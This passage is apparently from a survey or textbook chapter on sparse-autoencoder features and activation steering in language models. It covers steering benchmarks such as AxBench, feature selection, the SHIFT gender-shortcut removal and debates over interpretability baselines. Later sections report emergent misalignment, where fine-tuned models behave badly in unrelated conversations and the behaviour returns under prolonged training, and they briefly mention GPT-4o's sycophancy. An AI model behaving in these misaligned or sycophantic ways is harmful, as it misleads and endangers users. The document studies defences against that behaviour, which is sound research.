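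Trying a small edit before committing to a large one may be more informative than localization alone. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), finding where a model represents a piece of information only weakly predicted whether steering there would change the target without other damage. The best predictor was the model's response to a small trial intervention at the same place.

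## Steering and training with features from sparse autoencoders

Zavattari and colleagues had to collect examples of asking and acting to steer agents away from needless questions. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without such examples by learning to rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and label them afterwards. If a feature is labelled "baseball", turning it up should make the model write about baseball, so researchers can use a set of labelled features to run thousands of small engineering tests.

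### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. In a common design, it turns an activation x into feature activations fᵢ and then into a reconstruction x̂:

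fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and training sets all the w, c, v and b to minimize

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term penalises reconstruction error, and the λ term keeps most features at zero. For example, suppose there are three feature directions, p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals both 3p + 4q and 5r. The feature activations add up to 7 with p and q but 5 with r, so the λ term favours using r alone.

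In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and the reconstructions missed 1–15% of the variance. Researchers can keep the missing part, x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction, and add it back after changing a feature, so that the rest of the activation stays the same.

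### What a label predicts

A feature's label is usually based on the inputs that activate it. An automated pipeline collects the texts on which the feature is most active and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. To check the description, a model uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website, provides such labels for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

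Researchers turn a feature up by adding its direction vᵢ to the activation x (x ← x + αvᵢ), where α sets the strength. This steering shows what the feature's activity causes, whereas the label describes when the feature is active.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the words that activate a feature can differ from the words it promotes. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes words for hair, although other words activated it most. Turning it up to the right strength made the model write fluent text about a girl's hair.

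The label "primary" could therefore be accurate even though steering did not make the model write "primary". We would expect steering to do that only if we also assumed that the model writes about whatever the feature detects.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For the methods that need training data, they generated 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed it. The steered models then answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score was

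score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using five instructions and measured the score on five others.

They also tested how well most methods detected a concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

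| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
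| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE features did much worse than prompting and somewhat worse than subtracting one average from another, which is about the simplest way to find a direction.

A direction that reliably detects a concept can still be poor at steering a model to produce it. Selecting each feature with the training data instead of by its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The probe was among the best detectors but scored only 0.098 at steering.

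Wu and colleagues attribute low scores partly to the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract patterns. A low score could also mean that the label was right but the feature had little effect on the output, or that steering produced the concept but made the text incoherent. The overall score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues thought the benchmark had used many features unsuited to steering. To find better ones, they proposed an output score, a small engineering test of whether a feature has the effect its direction implies. They applied the logit lens to the feature's direction to find the 20 tokens it should promote, then turned the feature up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The score is high if one of those tokens becomes likely.

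The table shows steering scores for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE rows marked "rerun" come from Arad and colleagues, and the others from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
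| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection helped, but about three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 appeared in the rerun before any selection. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun used different instructions or that the language model's judgements are unstable. Either would make comparing scores across the two studies risky. Selection also removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for prompting and fine-tuning cover all the concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that its feature was removed.

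Some features hardly respond to steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that 2.7% of the features in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, and 46% in a later layer, did not respond within the range of strengths tested. The researchers had already discarded features that barely changed the output. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features that correlate best with a behaviour is not the best strategy. An SAE may split one concept among several features, and some lower-ranked features steer about as well as the top-ranked ones.

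### Labels from Stack Exchange

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to improve the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic. For each forum, they matched features to tags by how often the features were active in a post, and kept up to 50 of the best matches. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these features, choosing a separate strength for each.

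On several forums, the overall score was about as high as LoRA's in AxBench but below prompting's. As in Arad and colleagues' work, the comparison favours the SAE, because its features determined which concepts were tested. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, possibly because the new labels were simpler.

The score for including the concept is more informative about the labels. Steering came close to prompting on this score, so a feature matched to a topic usually made the model write about that topic. The rest of the gap between steering and prompting must come from worse fluency or failure to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less suitable for products but still useful for checking what a feature means.

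When they left out the output score, performance fell only modestly, so labels based on inputs alone were good enough to predict effects on the output. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues, who conclude that input activations are a poor guide to which features steer well. The two studies may have selected different kinds of feature. A feature that is active throughout a post about baseball seems more likely to affect the topic of a reply than one that detects the word "primary".

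### Does a more interpretable SAE steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well descriptions of its features predicted which texts would activate them, and scored its steering using AxBench's method. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steered better about 65% of the time.

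The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or slightly negative among the least sparse. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the features with the most accurate descriptions within one SAE are the best for steering.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning each one up changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selecting by output score. In Gemma 2 9B, the advantage over selecting by output score was smaller, at 0.289 against 0.255.

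They report that the link between interpretability and steering disappeared after this selection. But the correlation they calculated, −0.07, was between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection, not the final steering score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.2 to 0.4 and a less interpretable SAE's from 0.1 to 0.2. Both improve by 100%, but the more interpretable SAE still has twice the steering score. The finding therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features.

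A unit that detects a concept may not produce it, even in a model trained to have readable units. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a transformer whose units take values between 0 and 1 and combine like the logical operations "and" and "and not". Edits to these units in deep layers were 50 to 184 times more local than edits in an ordinary model. Most of the units in the feed-forward (MLP) layers were selective detectors, but only about half had outputs that matched a recognizable category of words.

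### Deleting a gender shortcut

Features can also help remove something from a model. Marks and colleagues tested this with short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender, and nothing in the training labels indicated that this was wrong.

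Their method, SHIFT, has three main steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's answers, and keep the features with large effects. There were 67.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it affects, and judge whether it is relevant to a person's profession. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
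3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. If accuracy on the intended task suffers, retrain the classifier on the original data without them.

The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

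| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

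Concept bottleneck probing is a baseline that classifies a text only by how closely it matches a list of concepts. SHIFT beat this baseline without any additional labelled biographies. With retraining, SHIFT predicted profession about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

This is strong evidence for the researchers' judgements about the features. Deleting 55 features at random would leave 12. On average, about ten of those would be features the researchers had judged irrelevant, so the classifier would probably still rely on gender. The researchers' choices also worked at least as well as choices made with balanced data, which showed directly which features carried gender. But the test required only that the researchers separate features relevant to profession from the rest. A feature labelled "female pronouns" might respond to women's first names instead, and deleting it would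 work equally well.

Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons, so they could not run SHIFT with them. Even when they used balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, the result was much worse than with features. This supports the claim that SAE features separate gender from profession better than neurons do. A simpler baseline would be to delete names and pronouns from the biographies, but that requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem.

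*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into an automatic measure of SAE quality. One version uses a probe trained on gender to choose which features to delete. This version tests how cleanly an SAE separates gender from profession, but not whether the features' labels are right, because it doesn't use the labels.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

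SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced in 2025, removes directions for an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. The training data stays the same, but the model can't use those directions to fit it, so it may learn something different. If researchers have identified the concept correctly, the model should learn the intended task without developing the unwanted behaviour.

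Two studies from 2026 apply this idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. Adding the chosen directions to the original model produced the misalignment, and adding them more strongly produced more of it.

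The chosen directions overlapped considerably with a direction for the model's usual assistant persona, so removing them might have worked by weakening the assistant in general. When the researchers took out the overlap and repeated the test, the misalignment rate was 0.0%. This control strengthens the evidence that the model needs these particular directions to become broadly misaligned. Removing the same directions from the weight updates, instead of the activations, had no effect.

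*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes a model for strengthening a fixed set of features during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the intended task. But the misalignment came back with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. The blocked features evidently helped produce the misalignment at first, but the model could learn to become misaligned without them.

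One baseline for this goal requires no understanding of the model's features. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of regularizing fine-tuning and found that the best overall was to mix in safety examples that an aligned model predicted much better than a misaligned one did. If this worked better than blocking features on the same task, developers would have a good reason to prefer it, but the random-direction control would still support the claim about the blocked directions.

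### The right answer without the expected state

A steered model can give the desired answer even if steering has not changed the intended internal variable. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested this on its position-tracking models by editing activations along the few directions that store part of the current state.

If the edit really changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the new state, so the edit's effect should depend on that move. The edited model gave the predicted next state 80% of the time in one mathematical structure and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits along random directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly.

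They then steered the model with a function vector, an average of attention-head outputs that represents a task. In the structure where direct edits had succeeded 80% of the time, this produced the desired next state 64% of the time. But only 6–13% of the steering vector's squared length lay along the directions that stored the state, so most of the vector did not change those directions. Later layers might have turned the rest into a change of state, and the model might also store the state in other places.

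The researchers also studied two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They compared steering against the activation the model naturally produces when the prompt shows the task correctly. As a reference, they copied these natural activations into every layer from the steered one onward. The table gives each intervention's effect on the answer as a share of the effect of this copying.

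| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steer by as much as the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steer at the usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steer equally strongly in a random direction | 18% | not given separately |

At the usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other directions derived from data and scaled to the same length had effects of 61–67%, more than the intended direction. In Llama, the intended direction did far better than all the alternatives. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence in Qwen, and stronger evidence in Llama, that the vector represents the past tense.

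These experiments used function vectors at one layer per model, not SAE features, but the same question applies to a feature. If turning up a feature labelled "the user is in France" makes the model mention Paris, the feature may only be promoting words related to France. A better test would be to ask the steered model which currency the user needs and which number to call in an emergency. If it answers "euros" and "112", the model is inferring other facts from the user's supposed location. Researchers could also test whether this happens when the feature is only as active as it would be on real text about France.

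### The dispute over baselines

Results like AxBench's have led to a dispute about how to judge interpretability research. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind favours what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose measurable tasks related to safety and judge their work by whether performance improves. Baselines are essential to this approach because they show when a prompt does the job better, in which case the team should use the prompt or find a task where access to the model's internals helps.

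A critic replied in 2026 that this combines the disadvantages of both approaches. In the critic's view, working with a model's internals takes extra effort, and the result still has to compete with methods that don't require it. Projects then survive if they improve the metric, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The critic would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

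The worry about selection is reasonable, because researchers might have abandoned SAEs before anyone tried SHIFT if they had needed to beat prompting at every stage. But the two goals don't require separate research programmes, since a single experiment can use a baseline to measure usefulness and a matched control to test the explanation. In the study of persona directions, removing random directions tested the explanation better than beating another defence could have.

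In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, defends the longer-term value of explanations. He compares AI without scientific theories to structural engineering without models of wind, and argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually. His examples include H3, Based and the registers in vision transformers. These show that studying a network can suggest useful designs, but H3 and the registers could have worked even if the original explanations were false.

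Potts also concedes that interpretability had not yet come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, the company noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit or a feature to find the cause. Potts would rely on behavioural testing for safety assessments in the near term, while investing in interpretability for cases where those tests stop working.

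Losing to prompting is good evidence that a steering method is less useful, at least when a prompt is an option, but it is very weak evidence about whether a feature's label is true. The models in AxBench had been trained to follow instructions, so we would expect prompting to win whether or not the label is right. Suppose steering loses to prompting 95% of the time when the label is right and 99% of the time when it is wrong. If we start out 50% confident in the label, a loss lowers our confidence to 49%.

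Testing the labels requires a different comparison, which would be easy to add to a benchmark like AxBench. The language model that judges the replies could score each one for the steered feature's own label and for labels from other features. If steering with the "baseball" feature produces text about baseball much more often than steering with the "chemistry" feature does, and the same is true across hundreds of pairs, the labels contain information about what the features do, even if prompting works much better than steering.
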